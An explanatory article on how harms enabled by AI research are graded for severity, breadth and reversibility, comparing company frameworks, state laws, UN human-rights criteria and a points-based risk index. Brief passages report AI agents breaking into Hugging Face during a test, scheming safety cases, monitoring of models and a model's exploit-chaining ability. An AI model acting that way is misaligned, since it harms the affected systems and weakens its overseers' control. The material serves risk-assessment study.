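# Scales of severity, breadth and reversibility for harms enabled by AI research

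## What is graded when a research result could do harm

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) can help people do harm as well as good. A method for copying voices, for example, is useful to both film editors and fraudsters. Before a laboratory or journal publishes such a result, someone may have to judge how bad the harm could be. Grading scales use ordered levels or formulas to rank harms from minor to catastrophic. Their designers disagree about what to include. Some count deaths and dollars, while others look at what each victim suffers and whether anyone can repair it.

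The question became a public argument in February 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and could write a page or more of coherent prose. AI researchers usually shared such models in full. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the large model's weights (its parameter values). In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It also admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision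 today" to withhold the large model.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the nine months gave the company time to study each size before releasing the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger versions got 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. Solaiman and colleagues found talk of misuse and a few explicit plans on public forums, but no large-scale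 misuse. They said they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

None of this settled how bad the harm could have been. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had offered only a bullet-point list of risks, with no rigorous assessment that outsiders could check. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that deceptive tools lose most of their power once the public knows about them, so the harm from GPT-2 would shrink as people grew sceptical. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" but could make it much worse by flooding it with short fake comments that create the appearance of public agreement. He thought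 scepticism would help less there, because people rely on language for almost all their communication.

Others argued about what withholding the model could achieve. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, accepted that fabricated text posed some risk to society, but thought that any of dozens of laboratories would soon produce a similar model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, remained undecided, but estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, based on renting ten servers for a month and doubling the total to allow for trial and error. A foreign power planning to interfere in an election could afford that, but a small organisation could not.

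Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced most of these disagreements about release to beliefs about three things: the risks of openness and of secrecy, whether restricting release works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Two people could therefore agree on the size of a harm and still disagree about release. In the GPT-2 case, though, none of these writers estimated the size of the harm, either in how many people the model might hurt or in how much money they might lose.

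### From a published result to a harm

A research result causes harm when it gives someone a capability and that person uses it to do something that harms somebody. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, mention a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The published result was a method of speech synthesis, the capability was software that could copy a particular voice, the act was the call, and the harm in a fraud of this kind is the money the company loses.

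*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) breaks the middle of this chain into three steps. Malicious actors must first become aware of the capability and believe that it will help them. They must then be able to deploy it, which depends on the skill required, how easily they can reproduce the work, and whether it fits what they already do. For example, a gang that already runs telephone scams can use a cloned voice without changing its methods. Finally, they must find the returns good enough to keep using it.

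Severity describes the harm itself, assuming someone has acted. Awareness and ease of deployment mostly affect how likely the harm is. For GPT-2, Cornell's credibility scores measured a capability, Howard's $100,000 was the price of obtaining it, and OpenAI monitored forums for acts of misuse. Nobody measured the resulting harm, which may be why so much evidence persuaded so few people. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane found that OpenAI's staff seemed to understand what the model could write better than how that writing would affect society. One of them told him that AI researchers had no idea how to think about toppling governments, so the company was consulting disinformation experts.

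The links are not fully separate. If a tool is easy to deploy and pays well, more people will use it more often, and the total number of victims will grow. A grader therefore has to decide whether to rate one fraudulent call or all the calls that the result makes possible. The grader also has to decide how far to follow the consequences. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "disinformation ratchet", in which a group uses faked media to win power and then uses that power to spread more of it. They think such indirect harms, though harder to foresee, may matter more in the long run than stolen money.

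What counts as "the result" is also debatable. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider the family of methods that a paper will lead to, because a weakness in today's model may disappear in the next one. For example, critics had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for use in propaganda, but later models soon began to overcome this.

### Gravity, breadth, reversibility and likelihood

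Severity is how bad a harm is overall, and most scales measure it by some mix of three parts. Gravity is how bad the harm is for one affected person. Breadth is the number of people affected. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily those people can return to their earlier position. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact*, a definition written for companies, has the same three parts under the names scale, scope and irremediability. Any one of them can be enough for an impact to count as severe under that definition.

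Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. It is not part of severity in this sense, but some grading scales combine the two, which can change which of two harms ranks higher.

Suppose a voice-cloning fraud is certain to happen and will take $5,000 from each of 10,000 people, but the police will recover the money and return it after a month. A second fraud has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would take $5,000 from each of 1,000 people, who would never get it back and would need five years to save it again. For simplicity, we count each victim's full $5,000 as missing until all of it has been returned or replaced.

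| What the grader counts | Larger fraud, money returned | Smaller fraud, money gone | Ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity and breadth | $50 million taken | $5 million taken | Larger fraud |
| Gravity, breadth and reversibility | 10,000 person-months without the money | 60,000 person-months | Smaller fraud |
| All of these and likelihood | 10,000 expected person-months | 6,000 expected person-months | Larger fraud |

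The facts are the same in every row. Leaving out reversibility, or adding likelihood, is enough to swap the two harms.

### Early lists of what to consider

While the GPT-2 release was still under way, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a fuller list of ten factors for researchers to weigh before publishing (*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, 2019). She thought OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and on bias in the model. The right-hand column below relates her factors to the terms above.

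| Factor | What Crootof asks | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Accident, misuse or a structural change in society? | The route to the harm |
| Harmed subject | Individuals, groups, societies, other living things, the environment? | Whose harm counts |
| Type | Health, rights, economic stability? Particularized or diffuse? | The kind of harm |
| Magnitude | How much damage, to how many? Can anyone measure it? | Gravity and breadth together |
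| Likelihood | How probable is it, and what resources would an attacker need? | Likelihood |
| Time frame | When might it happen, and is there time to prepare? | The chance to prevent or limit it |
| Permanence | Fleeting or long lasting? | Reversibility |
| Response | Can anyone limit, reverse or insure against it? | Reversibility |
| Information and power asymmetries | Will victims learn of the injury, trace it and obtain redress? | Reversibility in practice |
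| Opportunity costs | What benefits are lost by not publishing? | The case for publishing |

The row on information and power matters because money that a court could restore stays lost if the victim never finds out who took it. Crootof also asks how to avoid underestimating harms that can't be quantified, which is a problem for any scale that relies on counts. The list has no levels or weights, so two careful reviewers could answer all ten questions identically and still disagree about which of two papers is more dangerous. Crootof expected that there would rarely be a clear-cut answer, and noted that a researcher can always release a result later but cannot take it back once it is released.

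The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, returned to the problem two years later. Most of the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) concerns procedure: what authors should disclose, and how laboratories and conferences should review it. On the size of harm it is thin. The Partnership suggested that the field might sort research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels of the life sciences, and listed six features that might put a paper on a higher level:

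- it makes some activity vastly more scalable;
- it implicates vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics, such as race;
- it is a significant advance in a contentious domain;
- it departs radically from common designs or represents a paradigm shift;
- it enables the impersonation of humans or human capabilities;
- its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or degrade institutions.

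The list's scalability item concerns breadth, and its human rights item comes closest to severity. The paradigm-shift item concerns novelty, which may make a harm harder to foresee but does not make it larger. The list does not mention deaths, financial losses or permanence. The Partnership called the list incomplete and did not define the levels.

The Partnership warned conferences not to judge a paper solely by the severity its authors report, because authors who fear rejection will play down the danger. It also asked authors to focus on how much capability their own work adds, but conceded that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. A grade based only on the improvement could therefore be low even when the resulting harm is large.

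### Ranks and quantities

Once a scale has levels, people are tempted to do arithmetic with them. Whether they may depends on what the numbers mean.

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Biosafety specialists put the Ebola virus in risk group 4, the highest, which ranks it as more dangerous than a microbe in group 2. That doesn't mean Ebola is twice as dangerous, or that the step from group 1 to group 2 is as large as the step from group 3 to group 4. On a cardinal scale, the differences are also meaningful. Death counts are cardinal because the difference between 10 and 20 deaths is the same number of lives as the difference between 110 and 120.

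Only the order of the levels matters on an ordinal scale, so a designer could relabel levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 3 and 10 without changing any information. But relabelling can change how harms compare when their scores are multiplied or added. Suppose one harm has gravity 4 and breadth 1, and another has gravity 2 and breadth 3. Their products are 4 and 6, so the second looks worse. After the relabelling, the products are 10 and 6, so the first looks worse. The sums are both 5 with the old labels, but 11 and 5 with the new ones.

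Adding level numbers can be sound if each level stands for a known quantity. Suppose every step up in gravity means ten times as bad for each victim, and every step up in breadth means ten times as many victims. The level numbers are then logarithms, so adding them ranks harms exactly as multiplying the real quantities would, since log(*g* × *b*) = log *g* + log *b*. The two harms above would tie, as their sums did with the original labels. Multiplying their level numbers, which gives 4 and 6, would still wrongly rank one above the other. Counting victims in tens and hundreds is straightforward, but the claim that one injury is ten times as bad as another is much harder to defend.

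Scores that combine severity with likelihood can also rank a minor harm above a catastrophic one. Crootof mentions DREAD, a scoring method from computer security that some researchers have recommended for machine learning. It covers the potential damage, the reliability of the attack, the ease of carrying it out, the number of users affected and the ease of discovering the weakness. Analysts commonly score each factor and average the scores. Only damage and affected users describe the size of the harm. Suppose a catastrophic but difficult attack scores 10 on those two and 1 on the other three. Its average is 4.6. A petty attack that scores 3 on those two and 9 on the others averages 6.6 and ranks higher. That order may be sensible for a team deciding which software flaw to repair first, but it is a poor guide to how bad each attack would be.

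People who grade the harms of AI research have taken four main approaches. Some look first for mass death and very large financial losses, and put results that could cause them in a separate class. Others start with the harm to each person, so a grave or irreparable injury can count as severe even when it reaches few people. A third group puts deaths, money, privacy and other harms on one scale, so that a reviewer can compare any two results. A fourth uses a separate scale for each kind of harm, ranking a loss of privacy only against other losses of privacy, and leaves comparisons between kinds to judgement.

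## The case for putting mass death and very large losses first

Several AI companies, along with the states of California and New York, set a single threshold for harm and apply special rules to events above it, which are those that kill many people or destroy a great deal of wealth. They don't distinguish among harms below the threshold. People who favour this approach argue that reviewers and safety staff have limited time and should spend it where most is at stake. They also argue that rare disasters may account for most of the expected loss (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability), and that some disasters leave no chance of recovery.

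### Why the worst outcomes might outweigh the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument about recovery in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (nearly all future generations). Bostrom's severity levels, which are imperceptible, endurable and crushing, describe how badly each affected person fares, so they correspond to gravity. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. An existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, is pan-generational and crushing.

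Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants could live on for a very long time. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war.

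Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, the future contains 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 10^8 lives in expectation. This result depends on counting people who do not exist yet. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction saves 80 lives in expectation.

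Companies and legislatures set their thresholds far below extinction. An attack that killed five thousand people would be "local" and "crushing" on Bostrom's grid, and humanity would survive it. His argument about the lost future therefore can't justify a threshold of thousands of deaths, unless such an attack could lead to something much worse. The justification has to come from the claim about expected loss, which depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they become deadlier.

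The invented figures below show two possibilities. In the first, incidents that kill ten times as many people happen one-fifth as often, and in the second, they happen one-twentieth as often.

| Deaths per incident | Incidents (five times rarer) | Total deaths | Incidents (twenty times rarer) | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 400 | 40,000 |
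| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Incidents that kill a thousand people or more cause 80% of the deaths in the first case and 20% in the second, so a reviewer who looked only at those incidents would miss most of the deaths in the second case. The worst outcomes cause most of the harm when frequency falls more slowly than size grows. The claim that they will do so for harms enabled by AI research is a forecast, because there is little data on such harms.

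The argument from scarce attention is easier to check, because safeguards take computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful investigating systems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Few organisations could do all this for every harm their work might contribute to.

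Scarcity is a good reason to set priorities but a weaker reason to leave lesser harms ungraded, since a reviewer could rank them too and spend less time on them.

### OpenAI's line and its five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains which abilities the company tests for in its most advanced models, and what it must do when a model becomes too capable. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to a footnote, OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

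An earlier version, from December 2023, had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI had promised not to release a model above medium (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no practical part in the work. Some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, and others raised concerns about it.

Severity alone does not put an ability on OpenAI's list of "Tracked Categories", the areas it measures for each major release. The risk has to meet five criteria:

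- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people, using tools from before advanced AI, such as those available in 2021.
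- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Only the last criterion concerns reversibility, and a harm can meet it by being either immediate or irreversible. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would qualify because people would feel it immediately, even if engineers could restore the supply within days. A slow loss of control over AI systems would qualify if nobody could reverse it. The criterion excludes only severe harms that are both gradual and reversible. It therefore seems designed to test whether society would have time to respond, rather than whether victims could recover what they had lost.

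Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Self-improvement means AI that speeds up AI research, including work on its own successors. It kills nobody directly, but OpenAI included it because a rapid acceleration might be hard to track and impossible to undo, and might leave people unable to control what came next. A category can thus count as severe because of harms it would lead to only indirectly, after several further steps.

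The list omits persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It did not say which criterion they failed. They may have failed the last one, because propaganda usually works over months and opponents can answer it. They may also have failed on severity, because it is hard to attribute thousands of deaths to a change in public opinion. Propaganda is also not new, although its scale and cost might be. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

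OpenAI also took nuclear weapons off its tracked list, but for a different reason. Although they could kill thousands of people, OpenAI argued that building one takes classified information, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a second list, of areas that need more research, and said it would continue to train its models to refuse dangerous requests. The high bar was meant to give the largest harms the most attention, but under these criteria OpenAI gave one of them less formal testing because it could not measure the risk well.

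Once a category is on the list, OpenAI grades models by what they can do. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. "Critical" means it opens an unprecedented route, for example by helping an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI thinks a weapon of that kind could kill millions. In biology, the Critical level therefore corresponds to a larger harm, but OpenAI defines it by the novelty of the route. A model that helped ten times as many people carry out familiar attacks could do more damage and still rate only High.

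OpenAI first gave a Critical rating in September 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control. On 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in a browser component, it produced working attacks far more often than its predecessor. These tests measured the model's ability, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people such attacks might kill or how much they might cost. The company had used the severity line earlier, when it decided that cyberattacks belonged on the list.

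The framework may soon change. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, the company said it would extend the framework to cover safeguards throughout training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assessed the same three Tracked Categories.

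### Where other companies and two states draw the line

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had used almost the same figures earlier. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, "for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The definition covered only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Like OpenAI, it ended up testing what a model can do because those capabilities could lead to large numbers of deaths.

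When Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to cover manipulation, it wrote of expected harm "at severe scale" but did not define that scale as a number of deaths or dollars. Its researchers had explained why in a separate paper that year, which described severe harms as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity and said that society should decide which harms qualify.

That choice made it harder for outsiders to check the company's work. DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to show that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. In Barrett and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they complained that they could not assess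 a claim of safety without knowing how much harm it ruled out. They wrote that DeepMind had to make its own definition of severe harm clear as long as society had not agreed on one. They also objected that the company had not justified leaving out less severe harms.

The reviewers' own threshold was a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They did not apply it strictly. To show that severe harm does not require great cunning, they cited a faulty software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, which is less than half their financial threshold.

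DeepMind has a point about who should decide, because a company that sets the line also chooses which of its own possible harms escape examination. But a company that makes release decisions has to treat some harms as severe, whether or not it publishes the figure it uses, and outsiders can dispute that figure only if they can see it. Legislatures have also begun to set the line on society's behalf.

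California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by its contribution to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Serious injury therefore counts. If a chemical release killed ten people and seriously injured 60 others, it would pass the line. The harm must come from a single incident, and an AI model must have done one of three things:

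- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A fraud that people plan and direct would fall outside this definition even if it took $2 billion.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Amendments agreed with the governor matched the definition to California's, including its threshold of 50 people and its treatment of serious injury. The act takes effect in January 2027.

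OpenAI now uses two severity thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That wording omits the serious injuries included in California's law, although OpenAI presents the figures as examples of what the framework covers. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, in keeping with EU rules. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

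| Source | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | Not stated |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | Yes |
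| California and amended New York law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |

The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. The death thresholds differ by a factor of roughly 40, if "thousands" means two thousand, so the scales also imply different dollar values for a death.

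The gap has had little effect on how OpenAI grades models. The highest biological level in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same definition as Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, and the level below it matches High. The cybersecurity levels are nearly identical too. If the company can lower its severity threshold a hundredfold and keep the same tests, the threshold can't do much to distinguish one dangerous ability from another. Its main use is to decide which kinds of ability to test.

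### Applying the line to a paper

These rules govern models and the companies that develop them. California's law applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than most university laboratories can run. The law would not normally cover a paper describing a new method, however dangerous the method was.

A reviewer can still borrow the casualty and loss figures. The descriptions of dangerous abilities are also useful, perhaps more so. A reviewer needs to know the field to judge whether a paper would help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but doesn't need a model to test. The reviewer should also consider what later versions of the method might do.

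The requirement that a risk be new also suits research papers, but the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, so a model that explained a recipe published in 2026 could still count as dangerous. California's definition instead excludes information from a model if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. Publishing a dangerous method could therefore reduce the catastrophic risk attributed to a model under the law, while making the method available to everyone. A reviewer who adopted California's rule would need to apply it to what was public before the paper appeared.

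Tests and safeguards are harder to carry over to papers. OpenAI could test Astra by running it against a browser, but a paper may describe a method that others will combine with many models, some of which do not exist yet. When a model gets a Critical rating, the company can train it to refuse requests, monitor its users and limit who has access. In one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. An author who publishes instructions in full has no such control over readers, so the reviewer has to consider the harm without safeguards, or decide to delay or withhold part of the work.

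The single-incident rule also fits papers poorly. It makes sense for an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, but a published method can remain in use for decades, and thousands of people may each do moderate damage with it. Under the California definition, separate incidents that each cost $10 million would never reach $1 billion, however many there were.

### What happens below the line

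The clearest objection is that a scale with one line loses most of the information about size. An attack that kills 40 people gets the same grade as one that kills nobody, and an attack that kills 60 gets the same grade as one that kills six million. Knight Capital's loss falls below every financial line in the table. Barrett and colleagues also mention the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. That is above a general $1 billion line but may be only a hundredth of the loss OpenAI's line requires. The larger voice-cloning fraud in the earlier example, which took $50 million from 10,000 people, would need to be twenty times larger to reach the lowest line and thousands of times larger to reach the highest.

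Smaller incidents can also reveal a danger of larger ones. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but OpenAI suspended training, rebuilt parts of its research environment and tightened its monitoring. The company was right to respond to what the incident suggested about future systems, and it would have had no reason to do so if it had graded the incident only by its damage. Defenders of the high threshold can reply that their scale measures the worst plausible outcome of an ability, and that a small incident is evidence about that outcome. This is a fair answer, but it helps only when the small harm is the same kind as a catastrophic one. It doesn't cover a tool for harassing individuals, for example, which can ruin lives even if it never leads to mass death.

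OpenAI's main defence of the *Preparedness Framework* is that the company's other policies deal with lesser harms. Its rules against political manipulation, for example, require no minimum number of deaths. California's law also covers lesser harms. The threshold of 50 applies to how companies plan for catastrophes, but developers must report certain incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, if they cause even one death or bodily injury.

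This defence works where the other policies exist and take the size of harms into account. OpenAI has staff who investigate influence operations, and can close the accounts of people who run them. A conference committee that borrows the threshold for catastrophic harm may have no other policy to consult. A paper that makes blackmail easier and a paper that harms nobody would then both fall below the threshold with nothing to distinguish them, and the committee could easily come to treat both as safe to publish.

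## The case for judging severity by what happens to each person

People who judge severity by what happens to each person call a harm severe if it is grave for those who suffer it, reaches many people, or can't be put right. They require no minimum number of deaths, so they would take seriously a paper that makes blackmail easier. The idea comes from human rights, which belong to individuals. If a stalker uses a new face-recognition method to find a woman who moved house to escape him, she is in just as much danger even if everyone else uses it to sort holiday photographs.

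### The UN criteria

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the usual source for this view. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011 as a standard for companies, though they have no legal force of their own. Under Principle 14, every company should respect human rights, and how much it must do depends partly on the severity of the harm it might cause. The commentary judges severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning gravity, breadth and reversibility. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with those that are most severe, or that would become impossible to repair if it waited.

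A harm needs only one of three characteristics (gravity, breadth or difficulty of remedy) to be severe, according to the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. One person's wrongful imprisonment can be severe because of its gravity alone. A leak of 50 million phone numbers might be severe because of its breadth, even if most of the owners get nothing worse than unwanted calls. In practice the characteristics often occur together, because graver and more widespread harms tend to be harder to remedy.

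The test for reversibility is strict, because money counts only as far as it helps victims return to a situation at least equivalent to their old one. Payment can reverse the theft of someone's savings but not the death of a relative. Harm can also become harder to repair with time. The United Nations gives the example of workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed. If the case takes a long time, they may have to move away to find other work, which makes it harder for the company to reinstate them.

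Gravity also depends on who the victim is. A leaked home address is a nuisance for most people but may be deadly for a political dissident. The UN therefore asks companies to consider groups at particular risk, such as children, indigenous peoples and minorities, and, where they can, to consult the people whose rights are in danger.

Severity in this sense is relative. A company ranks the harms on its own list against one another, and the worst comes first even if another company would think it mild. Under the guide, gross abuses such as genocide, slavery and torture always take priority. Otherwise there is no fixed threshold like OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths. Two laboratories could each describe their most harmful result as severe, and an outsider could not tell from the label that one was far more dangerous than the other.

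### Why severity comes before likelihood

Ordinary risk management gives probability and severity similar weight, but the United Nations makes severity the dominant factor when human rights are at stake. A low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Before putting off action on such a harm, a company has to consider whether anyone could repair the damage if it happened in the meantime.

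The rule exists because delay puts other people at risk. A company that postpones work on a reversible harm can still restore the victims if the harm occurs, but victims of an irreversible harm bear the loss permanently, even though they had no say in the decision. The rule also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a harm as improbable, which is tempting when nobody has good data on how often people will misuse a new method.

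In the earlier example of two voice-cloning frauds, this rule would rank the smaller one first because its victims never get their money back. Its one-in-ten chance of happening would not be enough to lower its rank.

The rule does not settle how improbable a harm must be before a reviewer can ignore it. With enough imagination, someone could trace a route from almost any AI paper to somebody's death, so if probability never counted, almost every paper would have a severe harm at the top of its list. The UN guide says only that low probability *alone* is not a good enough reason to rank a harm lower. It allows probability to affect the order in some circumstances, but gives no figure. A reviewer who borrows the rule should at least require a plausible route to the harm, as OpenAI does for its tracked categories.

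### The Risk Index Number

The UN criteria have no levels, so they cannot show how much worse one harm is than another. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wanted a more detailed method for AI. It turned to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which submitted a proposal in September 2021. In it, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, set out a questionnaire for teams that are planning an AI system. The answers give each possible harm a Risk Index Number:

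Risk Index Number = gravity + people affected + likelihood

The first two terms together make up severity. The points are as follows.

| Part | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor or moderate: no significant, lasting or temporary damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity (1). Serious: temporary damage (2). Critical: significant and enduring damage (3). Catastrophic: includes death, irreversible injury, loss of liberty and harm to the biosphere (4) |
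| People affected | Up to 10,000 (0.5). Up to 100,000 (1). Up to 1 million (1.5). More than 1 million (2) |
| Likelihood | Unlikely (1). Possible (2). Likely (3). Very likely (4) |
| Resulting risk | Low (5 or less). Moderate (5.5 to 6). High (6.5 to 7.5). Very high (8 or more) |

The team assumes the worst case for gravity. Leslie and colleagues justify this with the precautionary principle, which favours protecting people when there are reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is uncertain.

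Suppose one research result lets strangers put names to anonymous hospital records, exposing the diagnoses of two million people, and another leads to the deaths of one hundred people. A reviewer rates both harms "possible", which is worth 2 points. The gravity of the exposure might be "serious" if the embarrassment passes, or "critical" if patients lose jobs and relationships. Leslie and colleagues gave 3 points to both humiliation and discrimination in their worked example, so "critical" is probably closer to what they intended.

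| Harm | Gravity | People | Severity | Likelihood | Index | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two million diagnoses exposed, temporary damage | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Two million diagnoses exposed, enduring damage | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | High |
| One hundred deaths | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | High |

The exposure ranks below the deaths if its effects are temporary and above them if its effects last. A different judgement of how serious the effects are can therefore reverse the order, even though the number of people affected stays the same.

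The number of people matters much less. One death, a hundred deaths and ten thousand deaths all get the same score, because the lowest band for breadth covers everything up to 10,000. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths, which could therefore fall in that band. A rise from two thousand victims to two million adds 1.5 points, the most that breadth can add. If the second result killed two million people instead of one hundred, its index would be 8, only one point above the lasting exposure of two million diagnoses.

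Leslie and colleagues gave breadth half the weight of the other parts because they considered it important but supplementary. They added the points instead of multiplying them, reasoning that the categories are roughly logarithmic. Adding levels can be sound under that condition. Above 10,000 people, each tenfold increase in victims adds half a point. At that rate, a full point equals a hundredfold increase in victims, and the three points between a minor harm and a catastrophic one equal a millionfold increase.

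That view may be defensible for gravity, but it does not work for likelihood. Three points also separate "unlikely" from "very likely". If "very likely" means a 90% chance, "unlikely" would have to mean about one in a million for the arithmetic to hold. Most people would also call a one-in-a-hundred chance unlikely, and the index lowers the score of such a harm far more than its probability warrants.

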